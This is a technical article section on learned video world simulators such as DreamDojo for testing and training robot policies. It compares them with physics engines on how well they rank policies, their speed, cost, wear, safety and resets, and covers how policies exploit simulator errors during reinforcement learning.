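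The same simulator was also useful for collecting training data. An operator steered the simulated robot live and recorded 75 demonstrations of putting bags of chips in a basket. A π0 policy trained on these and 75 real demonstrations completed an average of 63 percent of the task on the real robot, nearly twice as much as one trained on the real demonstrations alone. But the combined set was twice as large, and each policy had only ten real trials. The experiment shows that simulated demonstrations can help, but not how many it takes to match one real demonstration. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, by Wang, Syed and colleagues, likewise uses one learned simulator to test policies and generate training data.

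### Physics engines doing the same job

Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a physics engine could rank policies trained entirely on real recordings. Their simulator, SIMPLER, approximates the real scene. They placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, took the objects' textures from photographs, and fitted the stiffness and damping of the arm's joints to recorded movements. They used typical friction values for each material. Across six policies and three kinds of task, the average correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056.

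When Li and colleagues varied simulated mass and friction within a plausible range, success rates changed by up to 15 percent, but the ranking of policies remained informative. An error in friction that would spoil a policy trained in the simulator can therefore be tolerable when the simulator is used only for testing.

Appearance strongly affected some policies. One, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colouring, but succeeded in 29 percent of attempts after Li and colleagues matched the colouring to photographs. To test whether this sensitivity was specific to the simulator, they wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base was more sensitive to the wrapping than another policy, as the simulator had predicted.

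Newer policies have been harder to rank. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five of them on nine tasks, in three physics simulators and on a real robot. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.79 for REALM (which runs on Isaac Sim), 0.73 for VLA-Arena (which runs on MuJoCo), and only 0.40 for SIMPLER. These findings don't contradict the 2024 result, because the robot, tasks and policies were all different. Chance also affected them more, because each policy made only about 45 real attempts under each kind of change to the scene or instruction.

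The averages hide large differences within a single simulator. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 when the wording of the instructions changed, but 0.24 when the lighting or image quality changed. Of the three simulators, only REALM matched the order of difficulty on the real robot, where unfamiliar objects hurt performance most and visual changes least. Briefly training the policies on REALM data before testing them there raised its correlation from 0.79 to 0.88, probably because its unfamiliar look no longer made them fail.

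Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an even broader comparison in *RoboDojo*, testing 30 policies on 42 tasks in Isaac Sim and ten of those policies on 18 different tasks with real robots. In simulation, the best policy succeeded in 8.8 percent of attempts, compared with 76 percent for skilled people operating the robots remotely. On real robots, the best policy succeeded in 12.8 percent of attempts, compared with 100 percent for the human operators.

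For the ten policies in both tests, average scores in simulation and on real robots have a correlation of about 0.70. The correlation drops to about 0.47 without π0.5, a newer version of π0 that ranked first in both. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. The real tasks were not copies of the simulated ones, so these figures show how well a general test in simulation predicts performance on different tasks with real robots, but they are a poor measure of how accurately Isaac Sim models any one task.

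| Simulator | Type | Policies | Tasks | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | Learned | Checkpoints of one policy | 1 | 0.995 |
| RoboWorld | Learned | 8 | Varied RoboArena tasks | 0.989 |
| Veo, altered scenes | Learned | 1 checkpoint | 5, with four kinds of change | 0.86 |
| DreamFAR | Learned | 2 checkpoints | 3 | 0.71 |
| SIMPLER, 2024 | Physics engine | 6 | 3 | 0.92 |
| REALM, 2026 | Physics engine | 5 | 9 | 0.79 |
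| VLA-Arena, 2026 | Physics engine | 5 | 9 | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER, 2026 | Physics engine | 5 | 9 | 0.40 |
| RoboDojo | Physics engine | 10 | 42 simulated, 18 real | 0.70 |

The learned simulators generally have higher figures, but the two types were mostly used to test different policies on different tasks. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, from the video-generator company Runway, offers a closer comparison. On policy types tested in both, it reports a correlation of 0.986 for Runway's own learned simulator and 0.98 for PolaRiS, a physics simulator whose scenes are reconstructed from real places. Both ranked the policies correctly, and the difference of 0.006 is too small to favour either type. On present evidence, a learned simulator can rank policies about as well as a good physics engine, and it needs only a photograph to start from.

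### Ranking policies and certifying one as safe

A learned simulator may rank policies correctly even when all of them are unsafe. Whether a robot can work beside people depends on how often it does harm, including in ways so rare that its developers have never seen them. Testing this requires accurate absolute rates, and Runway states that its study covers only the ranking.

A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that a policy injures someone in fewer than one attempt in 1,000 needs about 3,000 attempts without an injury. A policy that injured someone once per 1,000 attempts on average would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 without an injury (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A learned simulator can easily run that many. RoboWorld's 4,186 rollouts took 100 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, so 3,000 would take about 72.

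But the 95 percent confidence would apply only to simulated injuries. A policy could cause none because it is safe, or because the simulator never generates the accidents it would cause in reality. A physics engine has the same weakness wherever its equations leave out the cause of an accident. Li and colleagues write that they don't intend SIMPLER to replace real tests.

A simulator is more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out, because testers can check on a real robot whether a predicted danger exists. To search for dangers with edited scenes, Choromanski and colleagues had the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro select hazardous situations in which the right action depended on both the picture and the instruction. Then they ran the policy in the Veo simulator.

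When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard, which could have cracked the screen. Choromanski and colleagues then set up these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. They give no figures for how many hazards the simulator missed or how many false alarms it raised.

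Without force readings, the simulated collision also can't show whether the person would feel a light touch or break a finger.

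## Can a robot policy be trained or guided by a learned simulator?

A learned simulator can help improve a robot's behaviour in three ways. While the robot is working, it can simulate several possible actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Before deployment, a person or a policy can act in the simulator to produce demonstrations, which a policy then learns to imitate. A policy can also learn by trial and error in the simulator, through reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues demonstrated the first use with DreamDojo. Fan pointed to reinforcement learning in his April 2026 talk, but Gao and colleagues report none, so the evidence for that use comes from other learned simulators.

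### Choosing among actions while the robot works

In DreamDojo's planning test, an AgiBot robot again packed fruit, this time in 10 scenes. Five checkpoints of its policy each generated a short series of commands. The fast copy of DreamDojo produced a video for each series in one batch, a separate value model scored the videos, and the robot carried out the series with the best score.

The value model estimates how soon the robot will finish its current subtask, such as grasping a pear. It passes four video frames through DINOv2, an image network whose weights stay fixed, and combines the results into one number. Gao and colleagues trained it to predict the time remaining, using recordings labeled with where each subtask ends. If the gripper closes on the pear in one predicted video and stops short in another, the first should get a lower score, and the robot picks the video with the lowest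 score. Each score averages the estimates only up to the end of the subtask, because the estimate jumps when the next subtask begins.

Gao and colleagues tested planning with two groups of checkpoints. In the group whose success rates differed more, planning improved success by 17 percent over the best single checkpoint and nearly doubled it compared with choosing proposals at random. In the other group, mostly from late in training, planning also nearly doubled success compared with random choice, though the gain was smaller.

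Random choice is easy to beat because it often follows the worst checkpoints. The gain over the best checkpoint is more impressive but less certain. Gao and colleagues don't specify whether it is 17 percentage points or a relative gain of 17%, and 10 scenes contain at most 50 fruits. If success on each fruit were an independent coin toss, chance would typically shift the difference between two success rates by about 10 points. Planning also makes the robot wait for the video. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this delay but don't measure it.

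### Simulating only the risky moments

*DreamAvoid* (2026), by researchers in Hong Kong and at Northwestern University, did measure the delay. It uses a fast copy of DreamDojo, trained for their own two-armed robot, and runs it only when a mistake is likely to be serious. A small network checks the camera images once a second for signs that an important contact is near, such as a plug about to meet a socket. When it finds them, the policy, π0.5, generates eight versions of its next 50 commands by adding random noise to its usual procedure. DreamDojo predicts about 1.6 seconds of video for each version, and a value model picks the one with the most predicted progress.

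Each of these interventions takes 2.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card, almost all of it spent generating video. The robot needs one to three per attempt, which adds roughly two to six seconds to an attempt of 10 to 16 seconds.

The researchers tested four tasks that leave little room for error: putting a paper cup into a sleeve, plugging in a charger, opening the cap of a spray can and inserting a screw. With DreamAvoid, the robot succeeded in 116 of 160 attempts, or 72.5 percent, compared with 48.8 percent for the policy alone. GPC-RANK, an earlier planning method that uses a world model throughout the task, reached 54.4 percent. When the robot picked one of the eight versions at random, it succeeded only 45.0 percent of the time, so the improvement came from how DreamAvoid chose among them.

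In a preliminary test, the researchers checked whether an AI model could judge the commands for that selection directly, without a video. They asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to predict the outcome of 40 recorded attempts to plug in the charger. When given the joint commands as numbers, it was right 23 times, but it predicted failure for 39 of the 40 attempts. When given the planned hand movements instead, it was right 27 times. With DreamDojo's video, it was right 32 times and wrongly predicted failure only twice, although it missed six of the 22 failures. The margins of error overlap with only 40 attempts, but DreamDojo's video seemed to help.

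Those missed failures fit with DreamDojo's tendency to make policies look too successful. To counter this, the researchers trained the simulator and the value model on failed attempts and near misses as well as successes. The robot's success rate rose from 66.9 to 72.5 percent, but that is a difference of nine attempts and could be due to chance.

The robot still failed 44 times. The researchers found that in two attempts, the intervention came too late or not at all. In six, the value model had wrongly rated the chosen commands as safe. In the other 36, it had rated all eight versions as dangerous, but the method always executes the highest-scoring one. A more accurate simulator would not have prevented those 36 failures, because the robot needed a better option or the ability to stop.

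### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

Picking the action with the highest predicted success also favours actions that the simulator overrates. Suppose five candidates each have a 40 percent chance of success, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 63 percent on average, which is 23 points too high. With 100 candidates, the highest estimate will be about 50 points too high.

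If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the general formula is

average overestimate = σ × mₙ

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and mₙ is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for 100.

The robot loses nothing in this example, since all the candidates are equally good. If their real chances differ, choosing the best-looking candidate still helps, but by less than the estimates suggest. Suppose the real chances vary around 40 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors are as before. The best-looking of five candidates will seem about 26 points better than average but will really be about 5 points better.

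The main danger is an action that always succeeds in the simulator but always fails in reality. Suppose one candidate in 100 is such an action. A random set of five candidates will include at least one about 5 percent of the time, and a set of 100 will include at least one about 63 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning tries far more actions than that and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so once the policy finds such an action, it will keep repeating it.

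Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy's score rises because of the simulator's errors, with no matching gain on the real robot. This happens because training reinforces whatever scores well, and a false grasp can score as well as a good one.

### Demonstrations made in the simulator

A person steering a simulated robot is less likely to exploit the simulator's errors, because they are trying to do the task properly and won't repeat a strange movement just because it scored well. The DreamFAR experiment showed that adding demonstrations collected this way to real ones can help, but it didn't compare the two kinds. Wang, Syed and colleagues did so in *Interactive World Simulator*. Policies trained on demonstrations from their learned simulator performed about as well on real robots as policies trained on the same amount of real data. Policies' results in the simulator also correlated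 strongly with their results on the real robot.

Comparing equal amounts of data is the right way to judge quality. A person still has to perform each simulated demonstration.

To avoid that work, developers can let a policy act in the simulator, keep the attempts that look successful and train the policy to imitate them. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier work that used learned simulators to improve policies took this approach. Selecting the attempts automatically brings back the risk of exploitation, because the policy can be trained to imitate an attempt that was wrongly judged successful.

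### Reinforcement learning on generated video

Reinforcement learning uses the same closed loop as a policy test, and a network called the reward model judges from the generated images whether the task succeeded. Several recent projects then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that became popular for training language models. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting image, and training compares each attempt's reward Rᵢ with the others:

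Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s

Here R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in attempt i more likely if the advantage, Aᵢ, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If one of the two successes is false, perhaps because the simulator made a cup jump into the gripper, it still gets +1.6, so training reinforces the missed grasp as strongly as the real one.

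#### Shorter rollouts and fresh recordings

To give such errors less time to build up, *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts some simulated attempts shortly before the point where the policy usually fails. If a robot tends to drop a slice of bread just before it reaches the toaster, for example, the attempt can begin with the bread already in the gripper, so the simulator doesn't have to predict the whole approach. The simulator also keeps the first image of each attempt as a fixed reference, which stops the background from drifting.

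The policy changes as it learns, so it may begin to make movements that the simulator's training recordings don't cover. Jiang and colleagues pause once during training, record the improved policy and retrain the simulator on the new recordings. They tested this step on LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks, using its physics engine in place of the real world. Before the pause, the policy's success in the learned simulator could keep rising while its success in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterwards, the two moved closer together.

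The source of the recordings mattered more than their number. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, the policy averaged 75.8 percent success with a simulator trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy. Adding another 1,000 recordings of the original policy raised the average to only 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent.

Reinforcement learning in the simulator raised a real Franka arm's average success on three tasks from 51 to 80 percent. Most of the gain came from picking up a banana, which improved from 11 to 26 successes in 30 attempts. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, average success on three other tasks rose from 16 to 29 percent. The starting policy, OpenVLA-OFT, was weak on that arm. When Jiang and colleagues started from π0.5 instead, success on the Piper rose from 34 to 57 percent.

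#### A robot that plays by itself

In PlayWorld, Yin and colleagues had a robot record the slips and collisions that are rare in human demonstrations. A vision-language model generates a task, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, from an image of the table, and a general-purpose policy attempts it. The policy often fails, which makes the recordings more useful. The system can run unattended for up to eight hours, including overnight, and collected 30 hours of play in total.

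Yin and colleagues also compared a simulator trained on six hours of robot play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. The simulator trained on play predicted missed grasps, slips and collisions more accurately, but the two were about equally accurate on successful attempts.

They then improved policies first trained on only 5 to 10 demonstrations. These policies normally generate each action from random noise. Training left the policy unchanged and adjusted only a small network that chooses the noise, so the robot's actions stayed fairly close to those it learned from people. Another network estimated how far the task had progressed, and the reward for each step was the increase in that estimate since the previous step.

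On the real robot, success improved by up to 65 percent in two example tasks, with 20 attempts for each checkpoint. Yin and colleagues describe the baseline inconsistently. In their list of contributions it is the policy before reinforcement learning, but in their results it is a policy trained in a simulator that had learned from demonstrations.

In that demonstration-trained simulator, one policy learned to exploit the simulator's false successes, and its success rate on the real robot fell. But in several other runs, policies that behaved nonsensically in the simulator still improved on the robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that those policies had also learned something useful, and that the situations in which they exploited the simulator's errors never arose in reality.

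Longer training made the problem worse. As policies specialized further to small errors in simulated depth or contact, their simulated scores could keep improving while their real success declined. Yin and colleagues recommend using tests on the real robot to decide when to stop training, or keeping the policy close to its original behaviour.

#### Smaller rewards for doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, let the policy keep training but reduce its reward when the generated video looks unreliable. They compared generated clips with recordings of the same actions and trained a network to estimate how badly each clip departs from reality. During reinforcement learning, the reward becomes

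R′ = (1 − αH) R

where R is the original reward, H is the estimated unreliability from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, a success in a clip with H = 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1. Even the least reliable clip keeps 70 percent of its reward, so a false success can still beat an honest failure.

On 50 clips that people had checked, the network rated a false clip less reliable than an accurate one about 94 percent of the time. Image quality was misleading because the false clips tended to look better than the accurate ones.

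The effect on policies was mixed. With α at 0.3, the penalty raised success on one group of LIBERO tasks from 69.2 to 77.2 percent but lowered it on another from 64.0 to 61.6 percent. With α at 1, success on the second group rose to 66.2 percent. On a real G1 robot, which had to put tissues in a box and headphones on a stand, the policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts before reinforcement learning and 32 afterwards. The WoVR method succeeded in 29. Differences of three or five successes in 40 attempts could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

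#### Training the simulator on consequences

A failed grasp barely changes an image score, so *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a training step that focuses on what happens in the video. The simulator starts from the first image of a real recording and follows the recorded commands. V-JEPA 2, which was trained to predict hidden regions of video from visible ones, converts the real and generated videos into features that reflect motion and contact more than fine visual detail.

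A second network, the critic D, learns to give higher scores to the recorded videos than to the generated ones. The difference,

average D(recorded) − average D(generated),

estimates how far apart the two sets are, and the simulator trains to reduce it. The critic also receives the starting image and the commands, so a realistic video of the wrong outcome doesn't satisfy it. It judges four successive stretches of video together, because a false grasp may become obvious only when the arm lifts and the object stays on the table.

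Liu and colleagues tested whether this step made the simulator better at predicting when a policy would fail. In one LIBERO task, they moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the simulator's training data, and a fixed policy's success rate fell by 68 percentage points. The original simulator predicted a drop of 24 points, while the improved one predicted 60. Reinforcement learning needs accurate predictions in such unfamiliar situations because the policy will encounter them through trial and error.

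In the real-robot experiment, a two-armed robot stood bottles upright, picked up pens, stacked cups and inserted test tubes, with 50 attempts per task for each version of the policy. The policy succeeded in 31 percent of attempts before reinforcement learning, 39 percent after training in the original simulator and 51 percent after training in the improved one. The 12-point difference between the simulators is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). This comparison provides the most convincing real-robot result because it includes 200 attempts per version and separates the effect of a better simulator from that of extra training. Liu and colleagues had recorded 80 real-robot attempts per task to train the simulator.

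*DreamX-Phi 1.0* (DreamX Team, 2026) applies related ideas to a simulator for two-armed robots. It keeps failed attempts in the training data, gives extra weight to errors on the handled object and uses V-JEPA to keep that object's motion consistent. In an August 2026 snapshot of the WorldArena 2.0 challenge, a competition for robot world models, it ranked first on Track 1 and tied for second on Track 2. Such rankings compare simulators with one another and don't show how much training in one would improve a policy's performance on a real robot.

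### How much the policies improved

| Method | Real robot | Tasks | Before | After | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | Franka arm | 3 | 51% | 80% | 90 |
| WoVR | AgileX Piper arm | 3 | 16% | 29% | 90 |
| HaWMPO | G1 robot | 2 | 67.5% | 80% | 40 |
| GroundedDream | AgileX two-armed robot | 4 | 31% | 51% | 200 |

Reinforcement learning in a learned simulator can improve a real robot's performance, as Fan proposed in April, but none of these projects used DreamDojo. The success rates can't be compared across rows because the robots and tasks differ.

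The policies also had plenty of room to improve; GroundedDream's, for example, had learned from 10 demonstrations per task. A simulator that is wrong about one grasp in 20 can help a policy that fails half the time, but may be of little use to one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. In LIBERO, however, WoVR raised a stronger policy's success rate from 88 to 96 percent. The tasks on real robots were short and used scenes like those in the simulators' training recordings. Jiang and colleagues list as open problems longer tasks, which give errors more time to grow, and robots that move around, whose view changes more.

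### Exploiting a physics engine

A policy can exploit a physics engine's errors too, such as soft contacts that let a part slide in where a real one would jam. But engineers can expose such exploits by replaying an attempt with different settings, and varying the friction during training reduces the reward for exploits that work at only one value. DreamDojo and similar simulators have no friction setting, but they generate a somewhat different future each time, and Yin and colleagues found that this variety seemed to make policies more robust. Still, if no training recording shows a smooth cup slipping, the simulator may generate a firm grip in every future.

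A physics engine can calculate the reward from exact positions, whereas a learned simulator usually needs a reward model, whose mistakes a policy can exploit as well. PlayWorld tried using a vision-language model to judge success, but the model's errors often made training unstable. A policy trained in a physics engine can still exploit a careless definition of success.

Liu and colleagues checked the rewards from their learned simulator against LIBERO, which uses a physics engine. They replayed the commands from 4,608 simulated attempts in LIBERO, from the same starting positions, and compared the outcomes. Late in training, the rewards in the improved simulator scored 86 percent for agreement with LIBERO, compared with 80 percent in the original simulator, on a measure that gives successes and failures equal weight. To run the same check for a real task, a developer would need either an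 accurate physics-engine model of the task or to replay the commands on the robot.

Policies trained in GroundedDream's simulator succeeded almost as often as policies trained directly in LIBERO. The comparison favours the physics engine because Liu and colleagues also tested the policies in LIBERO, so its errors counted as correct physics. The fair test for a real robot would be to train one policy in a learned simulator and another in a physics engine, then run both on the same hardware, which none of these four projects did.

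## Does a learned simulator remove the limits of time, wear, safety and resets?

Learning by trial and error can take years' worth of practice, so a simulator for it has to be accurate and use little computing power. DreamDojo's rollouts avoid much of the damage, danger and resetting of the scene that practice on hardware involves, but they use a lot of computing power, and the network still depends on recordings from a real robot.

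### Time on one chip

The fast version of DreamDojo generates 10.81 frames per second on an H100 chip, and ten frames cover one second of robot activity. One chip therefore simulates 1.08 seconds of activity per second, which is only slightly faster than a real robot.

In the fruit-packing test, 20 attempts of 80 seconds come to 16,000 frames. The robot needs 27 minutes for them, plus the time someone takes to lay out the fruit. On one chip, the fast copy needs 25 minutes and the slower teacher needs 98. Gao and colleagues specify the fast copy for their planning test but not for this one, so they probably used the teacher. If so, a single chip would have taken almost four times as long as the robot's 27 minutes.

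A laboratory saves time by adding chips. With 20 chips, the fast copy could run all 20 attempts at once in 74 seconds. Twenty robots would be about as quick, but the laboratory would have to buy them and give each one a table, a bag and some fruit.

### Ten years of practice in two hours

Physics engines run far faster than DreamDojo. In his 2025 talk, as Boels retells it, Fan described simulated humanoids that went through ten years of walking practice in two hours. Ten years is 87,600 hours, so the simulation ran 43,800 times as fast as real time. DreamDojo would need about 40,500 H100 chips to match that speed.

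Boels gives the physics engine's speed as 10,000 times real time on a single graphics card. *Simulation and Human Mocap* includes Nvidia's account of HOVER, a small network that controls a humanoid's body. HOVER went through a year of practice in about 50 minutes on one card, which agrees with Boels's figure. At that rate, simulating ten years in two hours takes four or five cards. DreamDojo would need eleven months on one H100 to simulate HOVER's single year.

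Physics engines are fast even on ordinary processors. *MuJoCoUni* (2026) reports 290,000 steps per second for a humanoid and 410,000 for a Franka arm, using 16 processor threads. If each step covers two milliseconds, those speeds are 580 and 820 times real time.

But these comparisons are unfair to DreamDojo, which produces only images. A walking policy can learn from joint positions and speeds alone, so the physics engine doesn't have to render images. A fairer comparison is with an engine that also renders camera images.

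*GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a physics engine with Gaussian splats, coloured blobs that reproduce a photographed scene. It draws about 10,000 images per second on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, at DreamDojo's resolution of 640 by 480 pixels. At ten images per second of robot time, that is 1,000 times real time. Simulating ten years of robot time in two hours would take 44 of these cards.

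*GS-Playground*'s speed comes from running 2,048 simulated worlds at once. Each world gets about five images per second, so an 80-second attempt would take nearly three minutes, but all 2,048 attempts would finish together. DreamDojo would need 42 hours to run that many attempts on one H100. The *GS-Playground* figure measures image rendering, so simulating the physics and running the policy could add to the time.

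The images also have to be realistic enough to learn from. Jia and colleagues trained a policy in their own simulator to grasp a block from camera images, then ran it on a real arm without further training. It succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. Policies trained the same way in three other physics simulators failed all 20 attempts each, apparently because the simulated scenes looked too different from the real one. This is one easy task, and the developers were testing their own simulator, but the gap is too large to be chance.

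### Where the engine's lead shrinks

A physics engine slows down when a scene contains many small interacting parts. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025) reports about 15,000 steps per second for most walking and handling tasks on an RTX 4090. Digging in loose soil, which the engine simulates as particles, ran at about 40 steps per second, regardless of how many copies of the scene ran in parallel. DreamDojo takes as long to generate a frame of sand as a frame of a wooden block, because it divides every image into the same number of patches. A learned simulator could therefore be faster for materials like sand and soil, if it makes them move realistically.

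A large policy also narrows the speed gap. When Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 in their RoboDojo benchmark, the whole system ran at 64 interactions per second, even though the policy ran on a separate server, and took just over seven hours to process 1.64 million frames. At that rate, the fruit-packing test's 16,000 frames would take about four minutes. DreamDojo's 25 minutes don't include the policy's computing time, so the physics engine would still be faster, but by a factor of about six instead of a thousand.

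Learned simulators are getting faster as well. *Hydra-0* (2026) reaches 62 frames per second on one H100, at a slightly higher resolution than DreamDojo's, mainly because its developers cut the number of network runs for an 81-frame clip from 153 to 15. That speed excludes the final step of turning compressed frames into images, so *Hydra-0* would be somewhat slower for a policy that needs images as input.

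Running several rollouts together may also speed up generation. According to *DreamAvoid*, a fast copy of DreamDojo takes about 2 seconds to generate one 13-frame clip on an RTX 4090, but an intervention that compares eight clips took 2.1 seconds. If one card generated all eight, it produced about 50 frames per second, which is five times real time at ten frames per second of robot time. Simulating ten years in two hours would then take about 9,000 cards, still 200 times as many as *GS-Playground* would need.

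| Simulator | Hardware | Camera images | Simulated seconds per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac, training HOVER | One graphics card | No | About 10,500 |
| *MuJoCoUni*, humanoid | 16 processor threads | No | About 580 |
| *GS-Playground* | One RTX 4090 | Yes | About 1,000 |
| *Hydra-0* | One H100 | Still compressed | About 6 |
| DreamDojo, fast copy | One H100 | Yes | 1.08 |
| DreamDojo, teacher | One H100 | Yes | 0.27 |

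The figures for simulators with images assume ten frames for each second of robot time. Physics engines have also become faster. Docca reports that Nvidia's Isaac Lab 3.0, running the new Newton engine, trained up to 2.5 times as fast as the earlier version with PhysX on a test in which a robot hand learns from camera images.

### What an hour of practice costs

The cost of running a real robot for an hour depends more on the person beside it than on the robot. Robots have become much cheaper. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000. Arms for his Berkeley laboratory later cost $30,000 each, and the ones at Physical Intelligence cost about $3,000.

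Suppose a robot has two $3,000 arms that last 6,000 working hours, so the arms cost $1 an hour. If the person who watches the robot and lays out the fruit earns $25 an hour, the total is $26 an hour. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and an RTX 4090 for 50 cents, DreamDojo's fast copy costs $2.78 per hour of robot time and *GS-Playground* costs about 0.05 cents. These prices are only illustrative, but the costs would still differ widely if the prices changed a lot.

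DreamDojo saves money only once its lower running cost has made up for the cost of post-training. Gao and colleagues used 128 H100 chips for 50,000 steps and don't report how long that took. At $3 per chip per hour, each day of post-training would cost about $9,200. The simulator saves that much over roughly 400 hours of robot time, enough for 900 fruit-packing tests. A laboratory that tests policies only occasionally would do better with the real robot. A company that compares dozens of policy versions each week might recover the money, especially if it wants hundreds of attempts per version.

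Someone also has to judge the videos. If a person watches them at normal speed for $25 an hour, DreamDojo costs slightly more than the real robot, and its only remaining advantage is that nobody has to lay out the fruit between attempts. A reliable automatic judge could therefore save more money than a faster simulator. Computing may get cheaper anyway. Shao reports that Reactor, the startup Nvidia backed in October, sells software meant to run world models faster and more cheaply.

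### Wear

Nothing wears out during a rollout in either kind of simulator. A real robot still has to work to prepare the simulator and check its results, and it is unclear how many hours this takes for DreamDojo. DreamDojo describes its robot recordings for post-training as small in scale but gives no total. Post-training used 25.6 million 1.2-second clips, or about 8,500 hours of video, but that counts every repeat. PlayWorld recorded 30 hours of robot play, and GroundedDream recorded 80 attempts per task.

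To record the small failures missing from DreamDojo's training data, developers have to let a policy bump the robot's fingers on the table and drop things. Making the simulator more realistic therefore causes some of the wear it is supposed to prevent. This can still be worthwhile, because developers can reuse each recorded collision in training as often as they like.

Wear is also a problem because DreamDojo reproduces the robot as it was in the recordings. If a gearbox loosens with age, the simulated arm still responds as if the gearbox were tight. An engineer can adjust that one joint in a physics engine, but would have to record the worn robot and retrain the network to update DreamDojo.

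For some tasks, a physics engine needs no robot recordings before training. Jia and colleagues trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot in 10 minutes and one for a humanoid in about six hours, then ran both on real machines. In the scenes they built from photographs, they set masses and friction by hand or varied them at random. Engineers who want a closer match to the real robot still have to record it to fit the simulator's parameters.

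Wear is less of an obstacle than it was when a laboratory had one $400,000 robot, because robots have become cheaper. A broken $3,000 arm is a smaller loss, but someone still has to spend an afternoon repairing it.

### Safety

A simulated arm can't break a plate or hurt anyone, so a policy can try dangerous actions in DreamDojo as freely as in a physics engine. But DreamDojo tends to make policies look too successful, so developers who rely on its results could let a policy control a real arm before it is ready.

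Suppose a policy knocks a glass off the table once in every 50 real attempts. A perfect simulator would show at least one such accident in 200 attempts about 98 percent of the time. If a simulator instead turned nine out of ten of these accidents into harmless near misses, the simulated rate would be one in 500, and 200 attempts would show no accident about two times in three (0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67).

KAUST's *Engineering the Data Layer for Physical AI* (2026), the announcement of a talk about the simulation company Lightwheel, says that an evaluator whose results don't correlate with reality "is worse than none". Lightwheel develops physics simulations and tests for robots, so the warning suits its business, but there is a good reason for it. A laboratory that has just watched 200 clean simulated attempts may not start a new policy at low speed with a person at the stop button, as it would without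 a simulator.

A physics engine can also give false reassurance, but it calculates contact forces, which DreamDojo's video lacks. Developers can therefore set a limit on how hard the hand may press and penalise every attempt that exceeds it, although the forces are only as accurate as the contact model.

Real practice is more dangerous for some tasks than for others. Levine told Patel that nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone, whereas a child can wash dishes without someone standing by to intervene. Some mistakes break dishes, but a robot that folds a T-shirt badly can see the mistake, fix it and learn from it. Safety is therefore a weaker argument for simulation when a small arm does light household work than when a heavy humanoid works near people.

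### Resets

DreamDojo resets by loading an image, and its fast copy resets by loading the last 12 frames. A developer can save the moment before the gripper touches a pear and try a hundred grasps from there. The same method can undo slicing a tomato or spilling a drink, which is impossible with real objects.

For the fruit-packing test, someone still had to lay out 20 real arrangements for the starting images. The same images can be reused to test every later version of the policy, so testing ten versions takes 20 layouts with DreamDojo, compared with 200 on a real robot. Some real robots also don't need a person to reset the scene. In PlayWorld, if the robot left a carrot in the wrong place, the next attempt started with the carrot there.

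A physics engine's reset is more complete because it restores everything the engine stores, including what a camera can't see. For example, a developer using an engine can make a closed cardboard box weigh 2 kg in one attempt and 5 kg in the next, and find the weight at which the grip fails. DreamDojo receives the same image whatever the box weighs, and has no input for weight. The box may seem heavy in one rollout and light in another, but the developer can't choose which, or look up afterwards how heavy it was supposed to be.

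This makes learning by trial and error less efficient. When GRPO compares attempts from the same starting image, the box may be light in one and heavy in another. A poor grip may then succeed while a good one fails, and training will reinforce the poor one. These chance differences average out over many attempts, but at DreamDojo's speed each extra attempt takes a lot of time. A physics engine can give every attempt in the group an identical box and determine success from the box's final position, whereas DreamDojo's users have to judge success from the video.

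### Can practice in a simulator replace real data?

In an essay called "Sporks of AGI", Levine accepts simulation, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers as supplements to real robot data, but not as replacements for it. He compares them to a spork, which is meant to work as both a spoon and a fork but isn't very good as either.

He argues that what a policy learns from simulated video carries over to the robot only if the policy treats simulated and real video alike, and that more capable networks are better at telling them apart. Suppose a policy trains on a mixture of the two, and the simulated mugs shimmer slightly at the rim. The network may learn one grasp for mugs that shimmer and another for mugs that don't, in which case the simulated practice doesn't help the real robot. Engineers could blur every image to hide the shimmer, but the policy would then lose detail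 it needs to find the handle.

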